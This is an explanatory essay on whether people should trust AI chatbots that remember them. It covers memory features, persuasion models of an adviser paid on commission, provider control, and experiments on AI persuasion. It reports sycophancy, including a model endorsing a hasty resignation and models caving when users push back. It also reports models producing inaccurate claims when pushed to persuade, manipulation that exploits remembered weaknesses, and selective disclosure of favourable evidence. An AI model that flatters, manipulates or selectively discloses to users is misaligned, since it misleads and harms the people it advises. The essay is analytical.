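# Trust in AI advisers that know their users, and when relying on them is appropriate

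## Advice from a system that knows you: the terms and the argument

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in ordinary language, and many people now ask them for advice about their own lives, such as whether to see a doctor, how to reply to a difficult message, or whether to take a job. These chatbots can also keep information about their users and draw on it in later answers. That information may give users good reason to rely on a chatbot's advice, or it may lead them to trust the chatbot more than they should.

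Suppose a nurse has talked to a chatbot most evenings for eight months. She has told it about her shifts, her quarrels with a manager, her savings and her poor sleep. One night she asks whether she should resign. The chatbot replies that she has sounded unhappy since the spring, that her savings would last about four months, and that leaving looks like the right decision. She resigns the next morning. Here the chatbot is the adviser, the nurse is the user, and the company that builds and runs the chatbot is the provider. The provider trains the adviser, sets the rules for what it remembers and earns money from it, but the nurse never speaks to the provider.

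The nurse is invented, but Scott Criqui, a human resources executive near Kansas City, is a similar real case. The Washington Post interviewed him for an article that Newsday also ran. Criqui gave an AI system a statement of his values and his personality test results, and he uses the resulting "personal coach" to check big decisions, including ones about his career. He also wonders whether he sometimes relies on it too much when he could talk to friends and co-workers.

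Estimates of how common it is to ask AI for advice depend on whether one counts people or conversations. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reported on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 68% of whom had asked AI for advice. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that among 1,163 American adults who use chatbots, 43% use them for major decisions and 34% say AI played a role in a career change. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes Claude, sorted about 639,000 conversations and found that people asked what they themselves should do in about 6% of them. Of those, 26% concerned work and careers. This far smaller share does not contradict the surveys, because someone who asks for recipes all year and once asks whether to resign counts fully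 in a survey but adds only one such conversation to the tally.

Emotional use is even harder to measure. In a Pew Research Center survey (2026), one in ten American adults said they use chatbots for emotional support. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) gives a figure of 27% of American adults who use the internet, but that figure covers entertainment and romantic chat as well as relationship advice.

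The way people ask for advice may also be changing. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 140,000 messages that 52 people had sent to chatbots since December 2022 and donated to the study. It separates requests for a verdict, an interpretation or a finished text ("What should I do?") from requests for help with one's own thinking ("What are my options?"). Among each donor's personal questions, the odds that a message was of the first kind rose by about 40% a year. As a share of all the donors' messages, such requests stayed roughly flat, partly because people asked less often for ready-made personal messages. The donors were a small group of paid volunteers who all used chatbots regularly, so the study is weak evidence of a general trend.

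### What the words mean

Reliance is a behaviour that can in principle be observed. The nurse relies on the adviser when she acts on its answer or lets it change her decision. Over-reliance is following advice she should have declined, and under-reliance is declining advice she should have followed. Appropriate reliance is defined in two ways. One is following good advice and declining bad advice, and the other is following whatever policy does best given what the user can know. These definitions can conflict, because a sensible policy will sometimes lead a person to follow advice that turns out badly. The nurse's question adds another difficulty, because there is no known correct answer to whether she should have resigned.

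Trust is an attitude. A user who trusts an adviser expects it to be competent and to serve her interests, and could be harmed if it does neither. The nurse could trust the chatbot's advice and still stay in her job for her pension. She could also rely on it with very little trust, because it is midnight and nobody else is awake. Rainie and Anderson's survey suggests that people often rely on AI advice without fully trusting it: 66% of users said they check answers against sources other than chatbots, and 73% said they follow AI recommendations at least sometimes, so at least 39% said they do both. Trust is warranted when it is caused by the adviser's actual trustworthiness and would change if that trustworthiness changed. Calibration is the match between how much a user trusts an adviser and how often the adviser is right.

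Confidence is narrower than trust. It is how sure someone is that a particular answer is correct. A person can be very confident in a calculator's answer without considering whose interests the calculator serves.

Persuasion is any change of belief or choice through communication. If the chatbot works out how long the nurse's savings will last and the arithmetic changes her mind, it has persuaded her, and nothing is wrong with that. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement. The chatbot would be manipulating the nurse if it brought up her worst quarrel with the manager when she was most tired, and her tiredness, rather than the reasons, changed her mind. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. It can mislead the nurse even if no one intends it to. In one of Anthropic's examples, which is close to the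 nurse's case, a model tells someone that quitting tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call".

Dependence is reliance that has become hard to give up because the person would lack skill, confidence, other sources or emotional ease without the adviser. Even after eight months of nightly conversation, the nurse is not dependent if they could stop next week and manage as well as before. Epistemic dependence is different and very common. It means holding a belief because someone else has the reasons for it, without being able to check those reasons oneself. Most patients depend on a radiologist in this way, often sensibly.

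### How a chatbot comes to know someone

Personalisation means adapting answers to an individual by using stored conversations, a profile, or traits inferred from behaviour. It usually requires no change to the underlying model. A language model produces its answer from the text it receives, which includes the user's latest message and a system prompt, instructions that the provider writes and users do not normally see. To personalise an answer, the provider's software adds material about the user to this text. Ireri (2025), in *What We Risk When AI Systems Remember*, likens the limited text a model can handle at one time to human working memory. Long-term memory is stored outside the model, in files from which the software fetches what seems relevant.

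The contents of those files have changed quickly. OpenAI's *Dreaming* traces the development of memory in ChatGPT. From April 2024 the system saved short notes, mostly when a user gave a strong cue, such as asking it to remember a trip to Singapore in July. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that reviews past chats and records what may be useful later, without waiting for a request. The 2026 version keeps a summary drawn from many conversations and updates it over time, so that after July it describes the planned trip as a past one.

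A Google DeepMind experiment shows in more detail what the model receives. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. For one group, each new day's system prompt included a running summary of the earlier conversations. Another group filled in an intake questionnaire on personality, habits and life events, which took about 26 minutes. A language model turned their answers into a portrait in plain prose, which went into the system prompt. A score on "need for cognition", a psychological scale, became "likes mental challenges", and a 4 out of 5 on another item became "often stays on task". Criqui's coach is a home-made version of this setup, with a values statement and test results.

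Connected accounts can give an AI adviser far more information about users than they type into a chat. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Google vice-president Josh Woodward (2026) describes a feature that is off until the user turns it on and links Gemini to Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search. He says that when he asked about tyres for the family minivan, Gemini suggested an all-weather set as well as an everyday one, citing photographs of family drives to Oklahoma. The system had inferred a need from behaviour, but such inferences can fail. Woodward gives the example of a system that might conclude from hundreds of photographs taken at a golf course that a man loves golf, when he goes there because he loves his son.

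### The worry as an argument

In April 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, looked forward to "AI systems that get to know you over your life". Ireri took the same prospect as a warning. Memory allows more personalisation, personalisation adds persuasive power, and the boundary between a useful adviser and a manipulative one then becomes very thin. With the missing steps filled in, the worry has four premises:

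1. Closer knowledge of a person raises the power to move them.
2. The user cannot know the adviser or its provider to the same degree.
3. So trust can grow from things other than reliability and loyalty.
4. Repeated reliance on such trust leaves the user less able or willing to check the adviser or to leave it.

If all four hold, an adviser that knows its users has an advantage over them that tends to produce unwarranted trust and then dependence.

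The premise that knowing someone gives power over her is familiar from human advisers. Someone who knows what the nurse fears, and what she has already half decided, can pick the argument that will reach her. Ireri adds that a person's doctor, employer and sister each know a different part of her, and hardly anyone knows her across a whole lifetime, which limits how much any one of them can influence her. A general-purpose chatbot may hear all of it. But the power to influence someone isn't harmful in itself, since a friend who talks the nurse out of a rash resignation uses the same power.

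The imbalance in premise 2 has two sources. The first is that the user can see only part of her own file. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps among the things that can shape an answer. OpenAI also acknowledges there that the memory summary users can read leaves details out, and that the sources shown under a reply may not include every factor behind it. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes the system refer to a fact less often but does not delete the original. The second source is the provider, because the nurse cannot observe how it trained the adviser or what it stands to gain from her staying in the conversation. In the same Washington Post article that Newsday ran, Alex Suarez, a retired psychologist who discusses art and her dreams with chatbots, said of the people in charge of the technology: "If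 you don't trust those guys, it's hard to trust AI."

A user who cannot inspect the adviser has to judge it by what she can perceive, such as that it remembers her sister's name, answers at once, is kind and often agrees with her. These traits have little bearing on whether its career advice is sound, and agreement is especially weak evidence if the adviser gives way under pressure. Anthropic's automatic classifier flagged sycophancy in 18% of the guidance conversations in which users pushed back and 9% of those in which they did not. But premise 3 is only that trust can grow from the wrong things, and the worry depends on this being common. In practice, trust may grow mostly from the right things, such as earlier advice that worked out or a check against another source.

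Premise 4 is about change over time. The nurse becomes less able to check the adviser if she stops talking decisions over with people whose views she could compare with its answers, or if she gets out of practice at weighing those views herself. Cheng and colleagues contrast such advisers with older decision aids such as a coin toss. Someone disappointed by the toss learns what she wanted, but a specific, confident answer leaves less room for that discovery. They suggest that people who let an adviser form their judgements may lose some of their ability to form them, and may not notice because the help feels good at the time. This concern motivated their study, but they did not measure the effect. The nurse may also become less willing to check, because any other adviser would have to start without the eight months of context this one has.

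Some of the four premises could be true even if others are false. If personal knowledge added little persuasive power, people could still trust chatbots for bad reasons and come to depend on them, but the chatbots' memory of their users would not be the cause. A user might also trust an adviser for bad reasons and still do well because its advice happens to be good. Problems would start if the advice got worse and she trusted it just as much.

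### The rival claim

Providers openly make the simpler opposing claim that knowing a person makes advice fit better. "The best assistants don't just know the world; they know you," Woodward writes. OpenAI illustrates this with pairs of answers to the same question. In one pair, a diver asks what to buy so that a camera can control its flash automatically underwater. Without memory, the assistant gives a general checklist and leaves the diver to work out which parts are compatible. With memory, it names a trigger for the diver's own camera and housing, and warns that probably no single trigger will work with both of the diver's flash units. The difference between these answers is easy to believe, even though companies pick examples that flatter their products.

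The claim is, if anything, stronger for personal questions, since choosing an underwater flash trigger requires only a few facts about equipment, while the right time to leave a job depends on nearly everything about a person's life. Cheng and colleagues worry about people handing such questions over, but they also observe that the answers depend on changing personal context and the user's own values. A nurse with four months of savings should probably get different advice from a nurse with none. Context can also help an adviser resist flattery. Anthropic describes a conversation in which a person asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. An older model changed its answer when the person objected. A newer one explained that the messages were not clingy, but that the person had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

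Declining good advice also carries a risk, because some people may have no other source of it. Some users told Claude that they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. People who use chatbots for emotional and social purposes seem to see reasons both to rely on them and to be wary. In an Elon University poll covered in the Post's article in Newsday, nearly 60% of these users called chatbots moderately or very helpful with personal decisions, and more than a third said that chatbots agreed with them too much.

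The worry and the rival claim can both be true, because the same stored facts can be used to advise a user or to sell to her. If the nurse's file records that she has four months of savings, an adviser can use that to work out a realistic date for leaving. A provider that sells loans could also use it to decide when to offer her one.

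## What an adviser can do with knowledge the user lacks

The nurse's chatbot and its provider have several advantages over her, and removing one may not affect the others. They may have information she lacks, such as how often the chatbot's career advice turns out badly. She has forgotten most of what she said in eight months of conversations, but the software can retrieve it. She is also far more exposed to harm, since bad advice could cost her an income and would cost the provider a subscription at most. Finally, the provider has more control, because it can replace the model or rewrite its instructions overnight, while she can only accept the change or leave. If she switched off the chatbot's memory, she would reduce its advantage in memory but leave the differences in information, exposure and control much as they were.

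Economists have long studied markets where sellers have information that buyers lack. The standard example is the used-car market, where buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones, or "lemons". Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, built a small market of this sort with AI systems that knew nothing about their users. Participants worked on three tasks, including spotting deceptive hotel reviews, and in each round they could delegate the decision to an AI system from a pool of ten. Without information about quality, they used the systems too little when bad ones were rare and too much when bad ones were common. Seeing each system's accuracy score helped them avoid the bad ones, even though the score gave only partial information about quality. But participants who had full information still delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the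 time.

### Memory as a source of power

People who know each other forget much of what passes between them, which makes it easier to forgive an old quarrel or to change. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, argue that this changes when one side is an AI system with a long memory. They use "memory power asymmetry" to mean that one side can record, keep, retrieve and combine the shared history of a relationship much better than the other, and so can choose which parts to bring up and how to interpret them. The advantage grows as the system's memories become longer-lasting, more accurate, easier to retrieve and better linked across time and topics. It differs from an ordinary asymmetry of information because both parties were there when the events happened. Guarding the records perfectly would protect privacy but could still leave the provider as the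 only one able to use them.

Dorri and Zwick describe four ways memory can give an adviser or its provider power over a user. The adviser can choose when to remind her of the past, as when a financial chatbot brings up her regret about impulsive purchases last January. The provider can control the account of the relationship, since in a dispute over a refused loan it can produce old conversations while the user has only her recollection. The user may also find the adviser hard to replace, because if she leaves she loses the record of what she decided and why. Finally, the system accumulates information over the years about her fears, temptations and money troubles.

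Concerns about companies using personal data to influence people predate chatbots. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) describes the legal scholar Ryan Calo's worry that firms would search behavioural data for each person's weaknesses and might, for example, advertise to someone when she is tired. It also cites Tal Zarsky's "autonomy trap", in which a company shapes people's opinions by giving each person content that fits both their traits and its own agenda.

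Dorri and Zwick offer a theory and predictions but no data. They expect well-being to rise at first as a system remembers more, then fall once its memory spans many years and many parts of life. They also expect people to censor themselves in front of an adviser that remembers everything, even if it never misuses what it knows. The theory assumes a more faithful memory than current chatbots have; ChatGPT's memory summary, for example, leaves details out. Users can also often scroll back through the conversations the system remembers. Dorri and Zwick expect the harm to shrink when people can see and delete what the system keeps.

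An adviser's better memory can help the user, too. Suppose the chatbot reminds the nurse that she also wanted to resign in March, and that by April she was glad she had stayed. The reminder gives her a good reason for waiting that she had forgotten. Whether it helps her or steers her depends on why the adviser chose that episode over another, and therefore on whose interests the adviser serves.

### Who can change the adviser

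In February 2023 Luka removed sexually explicit role-play from its AI companion app, Replika. Users who had talked to their companions for months or years then described them as cold, or as a different person. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it markedly more flattering, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, uses these cases to argue that the debate about AI companions has focused on the wrong party, because philosophers have mostly asked whether an AI system could be a real friend. Lange instead asks who controls the relationship, and from where.

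Lange proposes three conditions that trust and commitment between two people normally presuppose. Each party's contribution must come from that party, not from an outsider's specifications. No outsider may have the power to decide how either party behaves towards the other. And no outsider may be able to replace either party while the relationship formally continues. Two friends meet all three conditions, but a user and an AI companion meet none, because the provider sets the companion's manner, can rewrite it at will and can put a new model behind the same name and stored conversations. Lange uses the term "unilateral relationship revision power" for the provider's ability to change how the system treats the user when nobody inside the conversation can answer for the change.

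This leaves the user exposed in a way the provider is not. Someone who tells a friend about her depression is also exposed, but the friend sees her distress, has probably confided in her too, and has to face her if he betrays her confidence. When she tells an AI adviser instead, the provider may keep what she said in its logs, and none of those restraints applies to it. Lange calls this displaced vulnerability. He concludes that it is wrong to design a product that invites users to expect what they would from a personal relationship while the provider keeps this power over them, although he allows that other considerations can outweigh the wrong.

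One objection is that many ordinary relationships have a third party behind them. For example, parents hire a nanny, set her hours and can dismiss her. Lange replies that parents cannot rewrite a nanny's temperament and have to find someone else if they dislike it. Another objection is that users know they are talking to a product, and the terms of service tell them so. Lange compares the provider to a financial advisory firm that scripts every friendly follow-up call. He argues that a contract clause denying any special duty would not cancel what the firm owes to clients whose reliance it deliberately encouraged. He adds that knowing who is responsible does not let the user hold that party to account within the conversation.

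These replies are good, but whoever can revise an adviser can also repair it. OpenAI made GPT-4o too flattering with one update, then reversed the change. Lange rightly counts the reversal as another exercise of the same power, but a user who wants sound advice should want somebody to be able to correct a faulty adviser. Lange exempts a companion that runs on the user's own computer under the user's control. Its user would avoid overnight updates but might also miss repairs.

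Lange's argument is about companions, and he applies only a weaker form of it to general-purpose chatbots, whose providers know that some people use them as companions and allow it. For advice, losing a familiar personality matters less than losing a track record. If the nurse's chatbot has advised her well for eight months, she has some evidence about how well that version advises. After an update, the chatbot will still have her sister's name on file, but it may be much better or worse at judging whether she should resign.

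### Selling to someone who sees through you

These accounts leave open how much a knowledgeable adviser could gain, and whether a user who understood its motives would be safe. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) answers both questions precisely for a simple case. A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants a just verdict, knows what the prosecutor wants and draws correct conclusions from the evidence. If 30% of defendants are guilty, and the prosecutor can choose which investigation to run but cannot hide its result, he can get the judge to convict 60% of defendants.

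The same arithmetic applies to an adviser that earns a commission. Suppose the nurse asks whether to buy a retraining course. The course suits the person asking with probability 0.3, the adviser can tell whether it does, and the adviser earns the same amount on every sale. Half of users are lenient and half are strict, and both types gain 1 from a suitable course. A lenient user has savings and loses 1 on an unsuitable course, while a strict user has none and loses 3. If *p* is the probability that the course suits her, a lenient user expects to gain *p* − (1 − *p*) from buying, which is at least zero when *p* is at least 0.5. A strict user expects to gain *p* − 3(1 − *p*), which is at least zero when *p* is at least 0.75. At 0.3, neither would buy without advice.

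An honest adviser recommends the course only when it suits the user. Each type of user then buys with probability 0.3, never wastes her money and gains 0.3 on average.

The adviser on commission also recommends the course in a share *q* of the cases where it is unsuitable. It therefore recommends the course with probability 0.3 + 0.7*q*, and a user who knows *q* will conclude from a recommendation that the course suits her with probability 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*q*). Raising *q* produces more recommendations but makes each less convincing, so the adviser's best policy is to raise *q* until the user is only just willing to buy.

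If the adviser knows that the user is lenient, it aims for a belief of 0.5. It must then recommend with a total probability of 0.6, because 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, and so *q* is 3/7. Half of her purchases suit her, so her gain is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. If the adviser knows that she is strict, it aims for a belief of 0.75 by recommending with a total probability of 0.4 (*q* = 1/7). Her gain is then 0.3 − 3 × 0.1, which is also 0.

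An adviser that cannot tell the two types of user apart has to choose one target for both. If it aims at 0.5, only the lenient half of its users will buy, so it sells with probability 0.3 on average. If it aims at 0.75, both types buy with probability 0.4. It therefore aims at 0.75, and the lenient user, who would have settled for weaker evidence, gains 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2.

All these users know that a recommendation may be dishonest. A naive user assumes every recommendation is honest, so an adviser on commission will always recommend the course to her. If she is lenient, she loses 0.4 on average (0.3 − 0.7).

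| Situation | Lenient user buys with probability | Lenient user's average gain | Strict user buys with probability | Strict user's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest adviser | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Adviser on commission, type unknown | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Adviser on commission, type known | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Adviser on commission, naive user | 1 | −0.4 | 1 | −1.8 |

Knowing the user's type raises the adviser's average sales from 0.4 to 0.5, entirely through more sales to the lenient user. When the adviser didn't know her type, it gave her better advice because she might have been harder to convince. But if more than two-thirds of users were lenient, the adviser would do better to aim at 0.5 and give up on the strict ones, and the lenient user would gain nothing even from an adviser that didn't know her type.

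How the adviser learns the user's type also matters. *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* (Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues, 2017) studies a sender who can only ask, and shows that in settings like this one asking gains the sender nothing. A lenient user would claim to be strict, because strict users get more reliable recommendations. To get her to tell the truth, the adviser would have to leave her the 0.2 she could get by lying, which would bring its sales back to 0.4. A chatbot doesn't need to ask if it already has her savings on file from a conversation about something else.

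Even without such a file, a seller might be able to predict how she will react. In *Algorithmic Persuasion Through Simulation*, Harris, Immorlica and colleagues (2023) let the seller test messages on a simulation of the buyer, such as a machine-learning model of her behaviour, before sending one. In this example, one test would be enough to tell a lenient buyer from a strict one, because a message that raised the probability to 0.6 would lead the simulated buyer to purchase if she were lenient and refuse if she were strict. They show that the seller's expected payoff is higher when its beliefs about the buyer are more precise. Telling the buyer about the simulation makes no difference in their model, because she can already see the policy that results from it.

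### How much depends on a known policy

All the results above, except the one for the naive user, assume that the adviser fixes its policy in advance and cannot depart from it, and that the user knows the policy. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend this for cases such as a prosecutor who must by law disclose what he finds, or a company that lets people try its software. This fits a chatbot less well. The same model answers millions of people, so its habits are a policy of sorts, but the nurse cannot find out the value of *q*.

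If the adviser were free to say whatever suited it in each case, it would recommend the course to everyone. A user who understood this would ignore the recommendation, and the adviser would sell nothing. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender who can commit does at least as well as it would under any other rules of communication, so 0.6 and 0.4 are upper limits with users who reason correctly. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) shows that, under certain conditions, a sender can reach the upper limit without commitment by running several tests in private and then either disclosing the most favourable result or staying silent. An adviser that ran several checks on the course and mentioned only the most favourable result would be doing something similar.

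A rational user is never worse off, on average, than with no advice, and loses only what honest advice would have added. To be worse off on average, a user must believe the adviser more than she should. Premise 3 of the worry, that trust can grow from things other than reliability and loyalty, would explain how this might happen. If a user is fully naive, the adviser no longer needs to know how much a bad course would hurt her, since she buys every time. It would gain more from knowing which users are naive, or at what time of night they become so. The model also treats persuasion only as a choice of evidence, leaving out flattery and pressure. Experiments are needed to find out whether personal knowledge makes real AI systems more persuasive.

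### The same knowledge in a loyal adviser

Suppose that the adviser acts in the user's interest but has weaker evidence. It sees favourable signs for half of the people who ask about the course. The course suits 60% of that half and nobody in the other half, which keeps the overall rate at 0.3. A lenient user who buys when the signs are favourable gains 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, while a strict user who does the same averages 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6. An adviser that knows the user's type can tell the lenient user to buy and the strict user not to. An adviser that doesn't know the type has to give everyone the same verdict, and should advise against buying because the average result across both types would be a loss of 0.2. The lenient user would then miss a gain of 0.2 in the half of consultations where the signs are favourable, or 0.1 per consultation overall.

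The adviser could instead report the 60% and let each user apply her own threshold, without needing to know her type. Its knowledge of users is most useful to people who want a recommendation or who would find it hard to work out how much risk they can bear.

An adviser on commission with the same weak evidence and the same file would instead recommend the course to the lenient user whenever the signs were favourable and in a fifth of the other cases. It would sell to her with probability 0.6 and leave her with a gain of 0. In the earlier case, where the adviser could tell exactly whom the course suited, honest advice would have given each user a gain of 0.3. The commission alone reduced the lenient user's gain by 0.1, and the adviser's knowledge of her type removed the other 0.2. The strict user lost her whole gain to the commission, even when the adviser knew nothing about her. In this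 example, then, the adviser's knowledge does harm only when its interests diverge from the user's, and the harm falls on users who are easily persuaded.

The adviser need not be perfectly loyal. Kolotilin and colleagues let the sender care about the receiver's gain as well as the sale, and find that in a broad class of cases the sender discloses more as its interests move closer to the receiver's. In the course example, an adviser that gave the user's gain more than a third of the weight it gave a sale would stop recommending unsuitable courses to a user it knew to be strict. For a lenient user, who loses less from an unsuitable course, it would have to give the user's gain more weight than a sale.

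How long a user takes to discover a mistake also matters. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) models a platform that learns which products are "glossy", meaning that they look better than they are. The platform's knowledge helps users when the gloss wears off quickly and harms them when it lasts. *A model of behavioral manipulation*, a plain-language account of this work, attributes both effects to the platform knowing more than the user. The gloss on career advice probably lasts, since the nurse may need years to find out whether the course was worth its price.

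Advertising gives providers a reason to put a sale ahead of the user. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), which models AI platforms that combine advertising with subscriptions, gives the example of a sponsored product comparison that favours a product less suited to the user's needs. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that adding a request of about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) removed the effect of sponsorship on recommendations in all twelve models it tested. However, users cannot rely on this defence when the sponsored product is harmful.

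ChatGPT now carries advertisements. OpenAI says that they do not influence the answers and that it tries to keep them out of emotionally vulnerable conversations (*OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, reports that the system picks them based on the topic of the current conversation, not past chats or memories. By that account, OpenAI keeps what it remembers about a user separate from the advertising. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announces a test of "Sponsored Agents", which businesses sponsor and people can talk to after clicking on an advertisement. These are closer to the adviser on commission. The nurse cannot check from inside a conversation that her file and the advertising stay separate, and OpenAI could change that policy as easily as it can update the model.

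## Whether knowing a person makes an AI more persuasive

In the course example, the adviser on commission sold more once it knew which users were easy to convince, but only because users differed. If all of them had been easy to convince, the adviser would have followed the same policy with or without their files. So the first premise of the worry, that knowing a person better makes it easier to persuade them, depends partly on how much people differ in what persuades them.

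In a direct test, the same AI system argues the same points to two similar groups of people but has personal information about only one group. Several well-known results come from other comparisons, which is one reason they seem to conflict.

### The largest experiments

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (Science, December 2025), gives the most precise estimate. Its three experiments collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 adults in the UK, some of whom took part more than once. Participants rated their agreement with statements about a political issue on a scale from 0 to 100. Most then talked to one of 19 language models, which was instructed to persuade them of a particular position, and rated the statements again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the difference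 between the groups' final opinions measures how persuasive the models were.

The researchers tried three ways of using personal information. The simplest was to add the participant's first rating, and her written reasons for it, to the model's instructions. The second was to fine-tune the model, or train it further, on earlier conversations that had changed people's minds. About half of these conversations came with the participant's rating, her reasons and nine other facts, such as age, political party and trust in AI. The most elaborate method used a reward model, a second AI system trained on past conversations to predict which reply would change a person's opinion most. It could use the same personal data, and it picked the best of 12 or 20 candidate replies at each turn.

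Personal information added an average of 0.43 percentage points across all three methods, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64, to an effect of 8.5 points. The gain is probably real, but it is only about a twentieth of the total effect. No single method in any of the experiments added as much as one point.

The reward model had learned from measured changes of opinion, with personal data available for about half of the conversations. Its results therefore help answer people who expect more from personalisation, who often object that experimenters merely paste a few facts into a prompt and hope the model will use them well. Personal data still added only 0.94 points in the best case, when the researchers combined the reward model with fine-tuning on freely available models. In the last experiment, which used leading commercial models, giving the reward model personal data added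 0.35 points, and the confidence interval included zero.

Other changes to the same systems had much larger effects, as these results from Hackenburg and colleagues show:

| Change to the system | Change in persuasive effect (percentage points) | Change in share of claims rated accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding personal information, average of all methods | +0.43 | – |
| Fine-tuning freely available models on persuasive conversations | +0.26 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
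| Choosing replies with a reward model, freely available models | +2.32 | −2.2 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.29 | −10 to −16 in the two most persuasive models |
| Replacing the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with that of March 2025 | +3.50 | −12.5 |

### Persuasion by volume of facts

The changes that made the models more persuasive mostly worked by increasing the number of factual claims they made. When told to use facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions. Across instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

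Many of these claims were wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI system with web search to check 466,769 claims, and its ratings largely agreed with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, the share of its claims rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The researchers also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would raise the persuasive effect from an average of 9.4 points to 15.9, and the share of inaccurate claims from 16% to 30%.

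The false claims don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations improved accuracy but had little effect on persuasion. Most likely, the inaccuracies arise because a model pushed to give many supporting facts runs out of accurate ones. A provider could therefore make its adviser less accurate unintentionally by training it on whether users come to agree with it.

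If these results carry over from politics to personal advice, the nurse has less reason to worry about what the chatbot remembers about her than about how easily it produces claims. Two dozen claims about pension rules, burnout and the market for nurses might do more to change her mind than a mention of her quarrels with her manager. She could hardly check them all at midnight, and deleting the chatbot's memories of her would not make that easier.

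### What the personalised message is compared with

The best-known figure in favour of personalisation is an increase of 81.2%. It comes from a debate experiment, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), in which Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had people debate either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents of each kind received personal information about the participant. The odds that participants moved towards their opponent's view were 81.2% higher with an informed GPT-4 than with an uninformed human. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this is not the same as an 81.2% higher chance.)

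That comparison changes two things, because the opponent is a machine and also has personal information. GPT-4 without the information already had 21.9% higher odds than the uninformed human, although that difference could be due to chance. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives about 1.487, so the information was associated with an increase in the odds of about 48.7%. The original article called this increase statistically significant, but in September 2026 the researchers corrected a calculation error and withdrew that statement. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) gives a confidence interval from a decrease of 2.9% to an increase of 127.6%, which is compatible with either no benefit from personal information or a very large one. Human debaters who received the information did slightly worse than those who did not, but this difference could also be due to chance.

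Lin and co-authors (2025) had a similar problem in their work on political chatbots. According to *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), participants in their first three experiments received answers personalised to their political preferences, and a later analysis identified personalisation as the most effective strategy. A fourth experiment added a group whose answers were not personalised, and found no significant difference between the groups.

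Earlier studies often compared a message that suits the reader with one that suits somebody else. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz, Teeny and colleagues had ChatGPT write messages for people with particular personalities or political views. In one study, participants found political messages more persuasive when these matched their own ideology, and they were willing to give more to politicians who used such messages. A participant who was one standard deviation more liberal would give about $2 more, out of $100, to a politician whose message was liberal rather than conservative. These results don't show that a matching message works better than a good message written for everyone.

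Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, made both comparisons. They showed Americans short social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities, some written by people and some by GPT-4.5. Each participant saw generic posts, posts written for someone of their own age group, sex, politics and religiosity, and posts written for a very different sort of person. Participants could then split a ten-cent bonus between themselves and the charities.

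In the first experiment, with 658 participants, posts written for the right audience raised no more money than generic ones, while posts for the wrong audience raised less. In the second, with 642 participants, correctly personalised posts received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for generic posts, a gain of about a quarter of a cent per post. Participants did not find the correctly personalised AI posts more persuasive. On a seven-point scale, they rated generic posts 4.94, correctly personalised posts 4.93 and posts aimed at the wrong audience 4.55. Without the generic posts for comparison, these ratings would have looked like a clear advantage for personalisation, although the difference came from the wrong profile making posts less persuasive.

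Experiments that compare personalised political messages with good generic ones have mostly found little difference. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues found that AI messages shifted attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, but found no evidence that tailoring a message to the reader worked better than using a single generic one. Hackenburg and Margetts reached a similar result in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024). They instructed GPT-4 to conceal that it was an AI and that it was tailoring its messages, to give tailoring the best chance of working.

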